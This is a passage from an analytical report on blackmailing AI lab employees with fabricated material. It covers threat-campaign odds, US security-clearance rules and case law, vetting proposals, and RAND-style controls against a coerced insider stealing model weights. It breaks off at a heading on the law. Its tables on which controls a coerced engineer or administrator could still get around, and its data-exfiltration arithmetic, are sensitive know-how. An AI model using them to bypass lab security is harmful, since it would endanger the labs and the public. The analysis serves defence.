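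| People threatened | Nobody reports at a 20% reporting rate | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

A spy usually needs compliance and secrecy. Suppose that 5 per cent of people report a threat, 0.5 per cent secretly comply and the rest ignore it. With 20 targets, the chance that someone complies and nobody reports is about 3.6 per cent. Adding more targets doesn't raise that chance, because each new target is more likely to report than to comply. With five carefully researched targets, a 10 per cent compliance rate and the same reporting rate, the chance is about 33 per cent.

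Mass threats therefore suit someone who doesn't mind being noticed, such as a criminal who wants a quick payment. They could also work for a spy who needs a password for ten minutes, if nobody reports the threats until after the spy has used the password. A spy who wants a source inside the lab for years has more reason to choose a few people and learn what would frighten each of them.

These calculations assume that whether one person reports is independent of whether anyone else does. In practice, people at the same lab may keep quiet for the same reason, such as a rumour that the company dismissed the last person who reported a threat. Suppose the reporting rate is 38 per cent at half of labs and 2 per cent at the other half. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that nobody reports a campaign against 20 people at one lab rises from 1 per cent to about 33 per cent.

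A blackmailer can create this problem deliberately by choosing only people who depend on visas or have relatives in the same country. He can also threaten one person at each of 20 companies. Even if several of them report it, each company may think its case is the only one unless the companies or the police share their reports. But once one target talks, others may too, as happened in the Korean councillors' group chat.

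### Which of these numbers have evidence behind them?

Evidence exists for some parts of the model, but almost none of it comes from employees who received fabricated threats.

| Input | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure after refusal (r) | A few cases, such as the Hatcher video | Too few cases to give a rate |
| Exposure after compliance (r′) | Ransomware payments and research on states | Measures how far targets trust a promise, not how often blackmailers break one |
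| Share of harm that survives doubt (h) | Experiments with warnings and denials | Viewers judged strangers or politicians, not a partner or colleague |
| Harm if fully believed (H) | None on a common scale | A guess that varies greatly between people |
| Cost of complying (C) | Legal penalties for some acts | A guess, especially about later demands |
| 10% success for careful threats | None | A guess |
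| 0.5% success for mass threats | The 2024 campaigns against officials | The demands were for money, and some people may have paid quietly |
| Reporting rate | MITRE's experiment, with at most 39% | The messages were not embarrassing, so 20%, 5% and 1% are guesses |

The size of the first demand, as the target sees it, affects her choice more than r′, the exact odds that the blackmailer will keep his word. With the other values for a fake unchanged, the result is 10.2 if r′ is 0.6 and 40.8 if she trusts him completely. A demand she sees as a loss of 5 succeeds anywhere in that range, while one she sees as a loss of 40 succeeds only at the very top.

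## How do security clearance rules deal with blackmail, and do they work for fakes?

Before the US government gives people access to classified information, it investigates their finances, relationships and past conduct, partly to find anything that someone could use against them. In theory, disclosing a secret to the right people removes a blackmailer's leverage. This works fairly well when the secret is real. If the material is fabricated, the target has nothing to disclose in advance, but reporting the threat once it arrives still helps.

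### How the US government decides on a clearance

Someone who needs a clearance fills in a long form about their life, and investigators check the answers against records and interviews. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has been the main agency for federal background checks since 2019. Adjudicators then compare the results with the US government's criteria for holding a clearance, the 13 adjudicative guidelines in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (*SEAD4*, 2017). The same guidelines apply to civil servants, soldiers and contractors, and cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

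Each guideline lists facts that may count against a person and mitigating conditions that reduce the concern. Adjudicators weigh all the reliable information about someone, good and bad, instead of adding up points. The directive calls this the whole-person concept. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, whether they took part willingly, and the "potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress". They may approve access only if it is "clearly consistent" with national security, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

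If a contractor's employee seems likely to fail a clearance review, the government sends a statement of reasons. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the employee can then take the case to an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a Pentagon tribunal. The government must produce evidence for any fact the employee disputes, and the employee must prove any mitigating condition. The losing side can appeal to the office's Appeal Board, but the board doesn't accept new evidence. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00375* (2025), an applicant told his wife his secret after the hearing, so the board could not consider it.

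In February 2026, the Department of War's general counsel, Earl Matthews, ordered DCSA to stop holding hearings for service members and civilian employees and to send those cases to the tribunal. According to the department's *Legal Determination* (2026), the agency that investigates someone may not also hear their case. Matthews also found that DCSA had failed to respect people's right to bring lawyers and witnesses.

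The guidelines had not changed by the summer of 2026. *ISCR Case No. 24-02163* (Cefola, 2026), decided in March, quotes the 2017 wording, and *ISCR Case No. 24-01190* (Hogan, 2026), decided in July, uses the same headings.

### Where the guidelines mention coercion

Coercion comes up mainly in the guidelines on foreign influence, sexual behaviour and personal conduct. The table also includes finances, because money troubles can make a person easier to pressure or bribe.

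| Guideline | What can count against someone | What can reduce the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence (B) | A foreign relative or friend, or a housemate, who creates a heightened risk of pressure; risky conduct abroad; signs that foreigners are trying to make the person more vulnerable | Ties unlikely to force a choice between countries; deep loyalties in the United States; prompt reporting of foreign contacts, requests or threats |
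| Sexual behaviour (D) | Behaviour that leaves the person open to coercion | The behaviour no longer gives anyone a basis for coercion; it was long ago or rare; it is private, consensual and discreet |
| Personal conduct (E) | Conduct, or hiding it, that leaves the person open to pressure, including anything that would damage their standing if known | Steps to reduce the vulnerability; correcting a lie before anyone confronts them; information that is unsubstantiated or from a doubtful source |
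| Finances (F) | Debts, gambling losses, unexplained wealth | Causes largely beyond the person's control; a serious effort to repay; documented grounds for disputing a debt |

The finance guideline is mainly about the risk that someone short of money will do something illegal to get it, and it does not mention blackmail. But people often pay blackmailers, and an investigator can find the transfers in the victim's bank records.

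The personal conduct guideline can cover legal activity. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 08-06969* (2010), the Appeal Board upheld the denial of a clearance to a man whose wife ran two pornographic websites. The board reasoned that the websites could harm his standing at work or in the community, so someone could use them to coerce him.

The guidelines are less clear about someone who has already given in. The guideline on crime in *SEAD4* counts it in a person's favor if they were "pressured or coerced" into the act and the pressure has since ended. The guideline on handling protected information has no equivalent. Its nearest mitigating condition covers inadvertent violations that the person promptly reported, but someone who copies a file for a blackmailer does it on purpose. A judge could still consider the coercion when assessing the whole person, but an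 employee who has handed over one document can't be sure of that, which makes the blackmailer's second threat stronger.

Since June 2017, a separate rule, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, has required clearance holders to report attempts to blackmail or coerce them into giving up classified or other legally protected information. A duty like this can make reporting less embarrassing, because the employee is following a rule that applies to everyone. The directive does not clearly cover ordinary sextortion, in which the blackmailer asks only for money. Investigators seem to expect people to report that too, which a network engineer learned when DCSA interviewed him about payments he had made six years earlier.

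### The purge of gay officials

In 1950 a Senate committee led by Clyde Hoey reported that gay people were unsuitable for government jobs, partly because spies could blackmail them. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War. Historians disagree about whether blackmail or money drove him. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" a security concern for all federal jobs, and agencies forced out thousands of people in the years that followed.

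The purge gave blackmailers much of their leverage. An official who told his employer he was gay would lose his job, so a foreign agent could threaten to expose him. John Vassall, the British clerk whom Soviet agents photographed in Moscow, faced a similar threat and also risked prison. The threat would have been much weaker if these men could have told their employers safely, although many would still have feared their families' reaction.

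As late as 1990, in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office*, a federal appeals court allowed the Pentagon to investigate gay applicants more closely than others. The court accepted that hostile intelligence services might target gay applicants. But people who are targeted can refuse to cooperate, so evidence of targeting doesn't show that they are unreliable.

In *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, a 1991 report for PERSEREC, the Pentagon unit that keeps the espionage records, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin examined whether gay people were a security risk. Of the 117 American spies then on record, published sources identified 6 as gay. Their motives were mostly money or resentment, as with the other spies, and all but one had volunteered. None was a known target of blackmail, though one claimed he had been coerced. Sarbin found no good reason to treat gay people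 as a security risk and recommended judging each applicant individually.

Six people are too few to show that blackmail never worked on gay officials, and it did work on Vassall. Other spies may have given in to blackmail and succeeded in keeping their sexuality out of the published sources. Still, the government ended thousands of careers over this supposed danger, and four decades later its own researchers found almost no sign of it among known American spies.

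In August 1995, President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in clearance decisions and told agencies not to draw conclusions about a person from orientation alone. The current guidelines repeat both points. A judge can still ask whether an applicant is hiding an affair, but the question is the same regardless of the partner's sex.

### Who else knows the secret?

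The tribunal publishes its decisions without the applicants' names. "ISCR" in a title stands for industrial security clearance review and means the case is about a contractor.

In September 2023 a business analyst in his twenties, who held a clearance, met a woman on a dating site. She secretly recorded him during a sexual video call and threatened to post the video unless he paid $5,000. He sent her $2,000 in Bitcoin, then another $1,000 borrowed from a friend. A month later she asked for $5,000 more. He refused, told his parents and went to the police.

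In *ISCR Case No. 24-01359*, Foreman (2025) let the analyst keep his clearance. By then the analyst had also told his supervisor, his close friends and his girlfriend, so the judge found the recording no longer gave anyone a basis for coercion. He had not gone to his security officer, but he told an investigator about the incident in a later interview, partly because he knew the investigator would see the police records. The judge took into account his youth, candour and remorse.

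Borgstrom (2024), in *ISCR Case No. 23-02154*, reached the opposite result for the network engineer, a 68-year-old who had held a clearance since 2017. That year he sent $200 to arrange a meeting with a woman from an adult website. A man then phoned and threatened to tell the engineer's wife. The engineer also received pictures of dead bodies. He paid between $3,000 and $4,000 in all, and stopped only after his credit card company and then his bank blocked the transfers.

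He told nobody for almost six years. When an investigator asked him about the overseas payments in April 2023, he promised to report the blackmail to his employer, but he had still not done so by his hearing in September 2024. His wife did not know about the hearing, and he said he would not tell her even if the blackmailer came back. The judge denied him a clearance despite his excellent performance reviews and a late report to his managers.

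The two men had paid similar amounts, and neither had told his security officer at the time. The most important difference was that the analyst had told the people whose opinion he cared about, while the engineer was still hiding the matter from his wife. A blackmailer could have used the same threat against the engineer again.

Applicants can sometimes get a clearance while hiding an affair from their spouse. In *ISCR Case No. 24-01134*, Hyams (2025) approved a clearance for a scientist who had a month-long affair in 2002 and still did not want his wife to know. When the judge emailed to ask whether he would give up national security information to keep the affair secret, he said no. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2017) also found that an undisclosed affair did not make an applicant vulnerable to coercion, because the judge believed the applicant would report any attempt.

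A promise like this is weak evidence, since hardly anyone would tell a judge that they would betray their country. Hyams had a better reason to be lenient, because the affair had ended 23 years earlier. The network engineer's behaviour under a real threat was more informative. He paid and kept quiet, and he admitted that he might have kept paying if the bank had not stopped him.

Reporting doesn't guarantee a good result either. Dorsey (2022), in *ISCR Case No. 20-03120*, denied a clearance to a sextortion victim who had gone to a security officer, because concerns about sexual behaviour, foreign influence and personal conduct remained. In the case Cefola decided, the government had already revoked a man's clearance in 2016 for paying for sex, and he kept paying for it for another eight years. The judge still considered him vulnerable to coercion. Disclosure seems to help most when the secret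 is a single event that is clearly over.

These cases were all disputed, and the tribunal doesn't publish a decision when adjudicators approve someone without a dispute. So the cases are useful for understanding how judges reason, but they can't show how many sextortion victims keep their clearances.

### What if there is no secret?

The analyst and the engineer had both done what the blackmailers threatened to reveal. Someone who receives a fake recording of herself hasn't done what it shows, so she had nothing to tell an investigator beforehand. She could pass the strictest background check and receive the recording the next day. Her clean record may help her employer believe her, but it doesn't stop anyone from threatening her.

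The guidelines on sexual behaviour and personal conduct concern what a person has done or hidden, so a fake should not count against its target under either. But one condition in the foreign influence guideline is a sign that foreigners "are acting to increase the vulnerability of the individual". A foreign intelligence service that sends someone a fake is doing this, so the target could become a security concern without having done anything. The best response, which is in the same guideline, is to report the threat promptly.

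Reporting a fake works differently from confessing a real secret. The analyst removed the blackmailer's leverage by telling people the truth about himself. The engineer has no secret to confess, but reporting the fake gets her help before the deadline and makes her less likely to send a document just to buy time. She also has less to lose by reporting than the analyst did because she isn't admitting to anything, though she may still find it very embarrassing to show the recording to a security officer.

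She can also warn her husband. The network engineer thought telling his wife the truth would end his marriage, but a woman who has done nothing can tell her husband that a fake may be coming, and he will probably take the news better from her than from a stranger. If he already suspects an affair, the warning may not help much.

If she secretly pays the blackmailer, however, she has something real to hide, even though the material is fake. Borgstrom's decision relied heavily on the fact that the engineer had kept the blackmail from his employer for seven years and was still hiding it from his family. A judge could be nearly as worried about someone who had secretly paid to suppress a fake.

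Background checks may help more when blackmail mixes true and fabricated material. Suppose a researcher told an investigator about a brief affair when she applied for her clearance, and a blackmailer later adds a fake recording to the true story. She can report the threat without worrying that her employer will discover the affair, because the government already knows about it and approved her anyway. If nobody had asked, she might have kept quiet about the fake recording to hide the affair.

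### Could a fake cost someone a clearance?

If the target refuses, a blackmailer could send the fake to the security office, and a former partner or a rival could send one too. An adjudicator might then treat it as evidence.

The rules give an innocent person some protection. The government has to support any fact that she disputes. Under the personal conduct guideline, it counts in her favour if the information is unsubstantiated or comes from a doubtful source. The same is true under the guideline on crime if there is no reliable evidence that she committed the offence. An anonymous video of unknown origin should therefore carry little weight.

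But Foreman explains that the government needs only substantial evidence, which a federal court has defined as "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". In principle, a judge could therefore accept a recording that is more likely to be fake than real. For example, if half the recordings examined by the weaker detector from the earlier calculation are fake, a recording it flags as fake still has a 36 per cent chance of being real. The legal standard isn't a percentage, and a judge must also consider the evidence on the other side, such as travel records. But the Supreme Court said in 1988 that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

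Accusations can also come back many years later. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00278* (Dorsey, 2025), the government's allegations against a defence contractor's linguist included a rape accusation from 2012. Police had dropped the charges within weeks at his accuser's request. The linguist denied the accusation, and had himself mentioned it to an interviewer in 2020. The dropped charges don't show that the accusation was false, and the government had other allegations against him, including lying on his forms. But someone who is innocent of what a fake shows might have to answer for it again each time she needs a new clearance.

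She could lose her access long before a judge hears her case. The guidelines tell adjudicators to consider suspending someone while they look into new information, and Matthews's memo left agency heads free to suspend access at any time. Limiting a threatened employee's access for a few days may be sensible. But if employees expect a long suspension, a blackmailer can truthfully tell them that reporting the threat could hurt their careers.

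Disputes take a long time to settle. The analyst applied for a clearance in December 2023 and got his decision in July 2025, almost 19 months later. The scientist who had the affair waited 22 months. A six-week furlough of the tribunal's judges delayed the hearing in the case Cefola decided from November to December 2025.

### Should labs vet staff in the same way?

Most people at AI labs never go through any of this, because their work isn't classified. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, includes a chapter on adapting government background checks for lab staff with sensitive access. It argues that ordinary commercial checks, which usually cover only criminal records and past employment, cannot detect foreign intelligence links or money problems that a blackmailer could exploit. A government check could also look into finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment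 and social media, and might include a polygraph test.

The chapter describes two ways to do this. The government could extend full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run a narrower check, such as one for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. In either case, the lab would match each person's level of clearance to the material they can reach, and would repeat the checks periodically or when their access changed. Staff with clearances could also read classified warnings about how foreign services target labs, which might help a lab recognise a blackmail campaign early.

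The experts behind the agenda ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place it in their top ten for importance. The chapter's main examples are the convicted Google engineer and North Korean operatives who got jobs under stolen identities, none of whom is known to have been coerced.

Vetting would do little to limit whom a blackmailer could target with a fake. Suppose 500 people at a lab have sensitive access and 50 of them have a secret that someone could exploit. If vetting uncovers 40 of those secrets and the people concerned deal with them, a blackmailer who needs a real secret has 10 possible targets left, but one who can fabricate the material can still target all 500.

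Vetting would also be hardest on foreign-born researchers. Executive Order 12968 limits clearances to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, estimated that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A lab that required full clearances for its most sensitive work would have to keep many of its best people off that work.

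Citizens with family abroad would face closer questioning too. In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a judge found that an applicant's connections to China raised three disqualifying conditions. Disclosure can't solve this problem, because Chinese officials can still threaten a researcher's parents in Shanghai after she has told her employer everything about them. The guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin, but rules about foreign relatives affect some groups of Americans far more than others. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. The purge of gay officials is a reason to ask for evidence before treating any group as easy to blackmail.

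Background checks also produce files full of real secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background checks, announced that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. The records included applicants' forms and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, and American officials suspected China. Someone who stole similar files on lab staff would know who was in debt and who had had an affair, and could use those facts to make a fabricated story more believable. Questions about mental health could also do harm by discouraging people from seeing a therapist, who might be the first person a frightened employee would talk to. Under the guidelines, counselling alone must not count against anyone, but a lab would have to convince its staff of this.

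Delay may become less of a problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that DCSA was trying to use AI for "little tiny decisions" that it would then pass to a human. But faster checks would not shorten a dispute before a judge. *AI Security Priorities* itself warns that overly strict vetting could slow research and drive away talented staff. Such vetting could also leave a lab dependent on the few people who had passed.

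Britain's closest equivalent to a top-secret clearance is developed vetting. Applicants fill in a detailed questionnaire, and officials check their finances and criminal records and speak to people who know them. A vetting officer then interviews the applicant at length about subjects including money, relationships and sex. As in the United States, the officer wants to know whether the person is honest and whether anyone could put pressure on them. Britain automatically barred gay people from posts that needed its highest level of vetting until John Major's government ended the ban in 1991. Unlike the American tribunal, Britain does not publish decisions on individual cases, so outsiders can't easily tell how it treats people who report blackmail.

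The British interview can't uncover a fake that nobody has made yet. But government departments are also supposed to provide aftercare, in which managers and security staff monitor people after they pass and encourage them to report problems. If an employee receives a fake years after her interview, already knowing someone she can call may help her more than anything the vetting officer found out.

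## How well do lab controls protect model weights from a coerced employee?

An employee who is blackmailed with fabricated material and tells nobody still has all the access her job gives her, so what she could hand over depends on the lab's technical controls. Good controls can make it very hard for one coerced engineer to copy a model's weights. They work less well against two coerced employees, and worst against an administrator who can change the controls. The labs have published some of what they do, but little that would let an outsider judge how well it works. Anthropic says that its ASL-3 security standard does not cover employees who can get access to the systems that process its weights.

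### Where threats to staff fit in RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, five of which rely on human intelligence. These include bribes, extortion, planted staff, financial or legal pressure on the whole company, and getting its leaders to agree to secret access.

Experts helped RAND score each attack method from 1 to 5 for each of five categories of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. The scores therefore don't show how well extortion would work at a lab with strong controls, and they understate the danger from repeated attempts. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about algorithmic secrets rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every category of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

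The table lists the measures RAND would add against insiders at each level. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Basic access rules and logs; insiders are not part of the threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Caps on access, approval by two people, temporary permissions, limits on outgoing data, background checks |
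| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | Limits built into hardware, confidential computing, logs that nobody can edit, a waiting period before sensitive changes |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, nobody working alone, personal protection for executives and staff with sensitive access |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, but the typical insider at that level is a disgruntled employee. An engineer coerced by a foreign intelligence service has an employee's access as well as a state's tools and instructions, so SL3 may not be enough to stop her.

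Protection against extortion appears only at SL5, where RAND recommends guards and counterintelligence support to make staff harder to threaten. It should start at a lower level, since minor criminals can threaten people too. Reserving bodyguards for SL5 makes sense because they are expensive, but they can't stop someone from emailing a fake recording to an engineer's husband, and the help she would need with that is much cheaper. At SL3, RAND does recommend training staff to recognise an approach and telling them clearly how to report it.

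In a 2024 report with Nevo as lead author, RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5). *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also by Nevo, proposed a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, is working out the details of SL5 with security engineers from the labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft standard, which should give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at every level would fill in a private version of the government's clearance form, and the lab would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and fifth would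 also have to report their travel.

Only people at the fifth level, who look after the weights, could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need government help. They argue that these limits make two-person approval for sensitive actions especially important.

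### Why technical limits matter most

Technical limits, such as a network that can carry only a small amount of data out of the building, work whether the insider is greedy, angry or frightened. A background check can't find a secret that doesn't exist, and good pay may not help an engineer who thinks a fake will end her marriage.

Controls that stop an employee from copying the weights alone can also protect her, because she can't give in to a demand for them, however frightened she is. A blackmailer who knows this has less reason to choose her, but one who doesn't may still threaten her or ask for something smaller that she can provide.

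At SL3, RAND would limit how many people can access the weights. No more than 100 could run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, no more than 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a lab cut access to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

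A cap of 20 people would leave a blackmailer who wants a full copy of the weights with far fewer useful targets than the 500 people with sensitive access in the earlier example. Each of the 20 would also be more valuable to him, and he might be able to identify them from their job titles. But a lab can give 20 people much more support than it can give 500.

Under the two-person rule, nobody can complete a sensitive action without a second person's approval. A coerced engineer could still steal model weights by sending an honest colleague a request that looks like normal work. The colleague can judge whether the request makes sense but may have no way to tell that someone is threatening the engineer.

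This estimate of the rule's value uses the same guesses as before: 10 per cent of carefully chosen targets comply, 5 per cent report the threat, and each person decides independently. With five targets, the chance that at least one complies and nobody reports was about 33 per cent. If the theft needs two people, the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

| People threatened | One person is enough | Any two people are enough |
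|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 20 | 32% | 23% |

The rule helps much less with 20 targets, because the blackmailer has many more possible pairs, so it works best with a cap on access. A lab can also have a system pick each approver at random instead of letting staff choose. With 19 other people to pick from, a coerced engineer has only a 1 in 19 chance of getting the one colleague who is also under threat. Thiergart and colleagues build their standard on American government guidance, which similarly suggests rotating these duties to reduce collusion.

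Under RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), nobody has permanent access to the weights, so staff have to renew their permissions periodically. A coerced engineer would need to ask for access and give a reason, which creates a record and may cause a delay. The control is weaker if her job regularly gives her a good reason to ask.

A hardware security key, a list of approved laptops and a rule that blocks logins from outside the company's network can make the engineer's password useless to anyone else. They do not stop the engineer, who has the right key and laptop and is in the right building. But a blackmailer then needs her to carry out the theft herself, which takes longer than the minutes needed to hand over a credential and gives her more time to change her mind or ask for help.

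**Limits on outgoing data** protect weights particularly well because weights are so large. In one of RAND's SL3 examples, a researcher can run any code on the weights but can take out only a gigabyte of results a month. Using the full allowance, one researcher would need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model. Two would need about 42 years, and all 50 people with such an allowance would need 20 months.

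A thief may not need the whole file, because RAND warns that a compressed copy with four bits per weight can still perform well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the copy is a quarter of the size, and the time needed to steal it falls to about 21 years for one researcher, 10 years for two and five months for all 50. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file.

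The allowances in the example are also too generous for a model of this size. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers with allowances of a gigabyte a month each could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A lab would have to set allowances according to the size of its model and the number of people who receive them.

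At SL4, the limit is built into the hardware, for example a cable that can't carry data any faster, so nobody can raise it through software. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate research. The SL5 draft would keep each group of machines with access to the weights in a single building and require encrypted drives for large transfers. Thiergart and colleagues say this could make it impractical to train a model across several sites.

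Labs have legitimate reasons to move complete copies of the weights, such as setting up a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy.

These limits do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which an engineer can explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing this knowledge among teams so that fewer people know all of it. They add that a lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. A blackmailer would have good reason to ask for the methods at such a lab.

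A computer normally has to decrypt data to use it, so someone who controls the machine may be able to read it. Confidential computing keeps the data inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's operator can't read. In RAND's version, the chip creates the key that encrypts the weights and never releases it. The chip runs only code that the lab has checked and signed, and that code can output the model's answers but not the weights.

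With confidential computing, an engineer with full control of the server would see only encrypted weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, but the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips in 2024 and still had gaps in 2026. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and chip makers do not guarantee protection against physical attacks on the hardware. An insider might also combine several permitted operations to get data out, and current systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

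A **tamper-evident log** records who did what and shows whether anyone has altered the record. Under RAND's SL4, the lab would send log entries through a one-way connection to a separate network so that nobody could edit them later. A log doesn't prevent theft, and the prospect of a later investigation may not deter an engineer who fears immediate exposure. The log is more useful if she later asks for help, because the lab can use it to check what she took, and she can use it to prove what she didn't take.

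### What could a coerced administrator do?

The people who run these controls can often weaken them. The table shows what a coerced employee could still do if each control worked as intended but was the only one in place.

| Control | One coerced engineer | Two coerced engineers | A coerced administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Misuse her access if she is one of the few | The same, if both are among the few | Add another person |
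| Two-person rule | Mislead an honest approver | Approve each other's requests | Change who has to approve |
| No standing privileges | Misuse a session that she needs for work | Renew each other's access | Grant longer access |
| Limits on outgoing data | Take a small part of the weights, or a secret that fits in a message | Take twice as much | Raise the limit, if software sets it |
| Confidential computing | Misuse what the approved code can output | Approve harmful code, if they are its reviewers | Approve harmful code, if she controls the signing key |
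| Tamper-evident logs | Steal data but leave a record | The same | Turn off logging but leave a gap |

Applying the two-person rule to changes in the controls, as well as to access, would address most of the gaps in the last column. At SL3, RAND would require at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this with a special command or a second route to the files. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect, which gives other staff time to notice a bad change even if two coerced colleagues approved it.

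Some SL4 measures are explicitly designed for more than one bad insider. No individual or pair should be able to reach the machines that hold the weights without further approval. RAND also calls for independent layers of security, two at SL3 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. Two layers run by the same administrator would not be independent.

Emergency exceptions to two-person rules create another gap. A lab may be tempted to allow them so that an engineer can fix a failing system at 3 a.m., when no second person is awake. But a blackmailer who learns about an exception can tell the employee to use it. RAND's SL5 allows no such exceptions, even if a critical service stays down for longer.

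Executives are harder to restrain because they can order other people to make an exception. At SL4, RAND recommends giving the security team the power to refuse such orders. It also recommends telling employees how to report suspected wrongdoing outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

### What Anthropic's standard leaves out

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic applies to models that could seriously help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the standard.

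Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a junior engineer could count. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, and it also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, including by compromising insiders. An engineer with weight access who is coerced by a foreign service is therefore outside the standard for two separate reasons.

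Anthropic says that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". But the report describes ten notable controls, and several would hinder a coerced engineer. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. The network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Technical rules stop staff from saving weights in cloud storage outside the company's control, and automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns.

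Four of the other controls mainly protect against stolen credentials: hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and blocks on requests from unapproved networks. They would do little to stop a coerced engineer working at her own desk, though they would make it harder for her to let someone else use her access.

The February report followed the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions listed the controls required for each standard, and Anthropic now calls those lists "overly rigid". The ten controls are therefore better evidence of what the company was doing in February 2026 than of what it has committed to keep doing.

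### What the other labs have said

In a 2024 post about its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that access to sensitive resources such as model weights often needed approval from more than one person, and that permissions could expire automatically. In 2025 the company said that it also limited outgoing data and had an insider-risk programme.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous model ability: SL2 for models that could give serious help with a chemical or biological attack, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Since SL2 does not cover insiders, a lab could meet the SL2 recommendation without any special protection against a coerced employee. Google may do more in practice.

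Meta's 2025 framework limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. xAI's August 2025 framework aims for security that would stop motivated non-state attackers. These statements don't establish how either company would handle an employee who already has access and is acting for someone else.

A *Financial Times* investigation from November 2026, which Constantin summarises, gives more recent information. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also separates private meeting rooms from public ones and has different entry rules for each. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff,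 and told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its Superintelligence Lab works.

Separate offices can limit what a coerced employee overhears, so they help protect research methods. They would also make it harder to plant a recorder like the one OpenAI staff found in September. They do less to protect weights, which an engineer normally reaches through a computer. Former intelligence officers may know how a foreign service pressures people, but the newspaper's account doesn't show whether these officers have changed what a threatened employee is supposed to do.

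Anthropic told investors about the risk in the documents for its stock market listing in November 2026. According to Constantin, the filing states that people using false identities have already tried to get jobs at the company, and warns that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has coerced an Anthropic employee. It does show that the company considers the risk serious enough to tell investors about. Nine months earlier, Anthropic's own report had placed many of the relevant employees outside ASL-3.

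*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about models that companies use internally, argues that security at frontier labs does not match what their most advanced models can do. If a lab uses its best model internally for months before releasing it, a coerced employee may be able to reach a model more valuable than any on sale.

### What does the law require?

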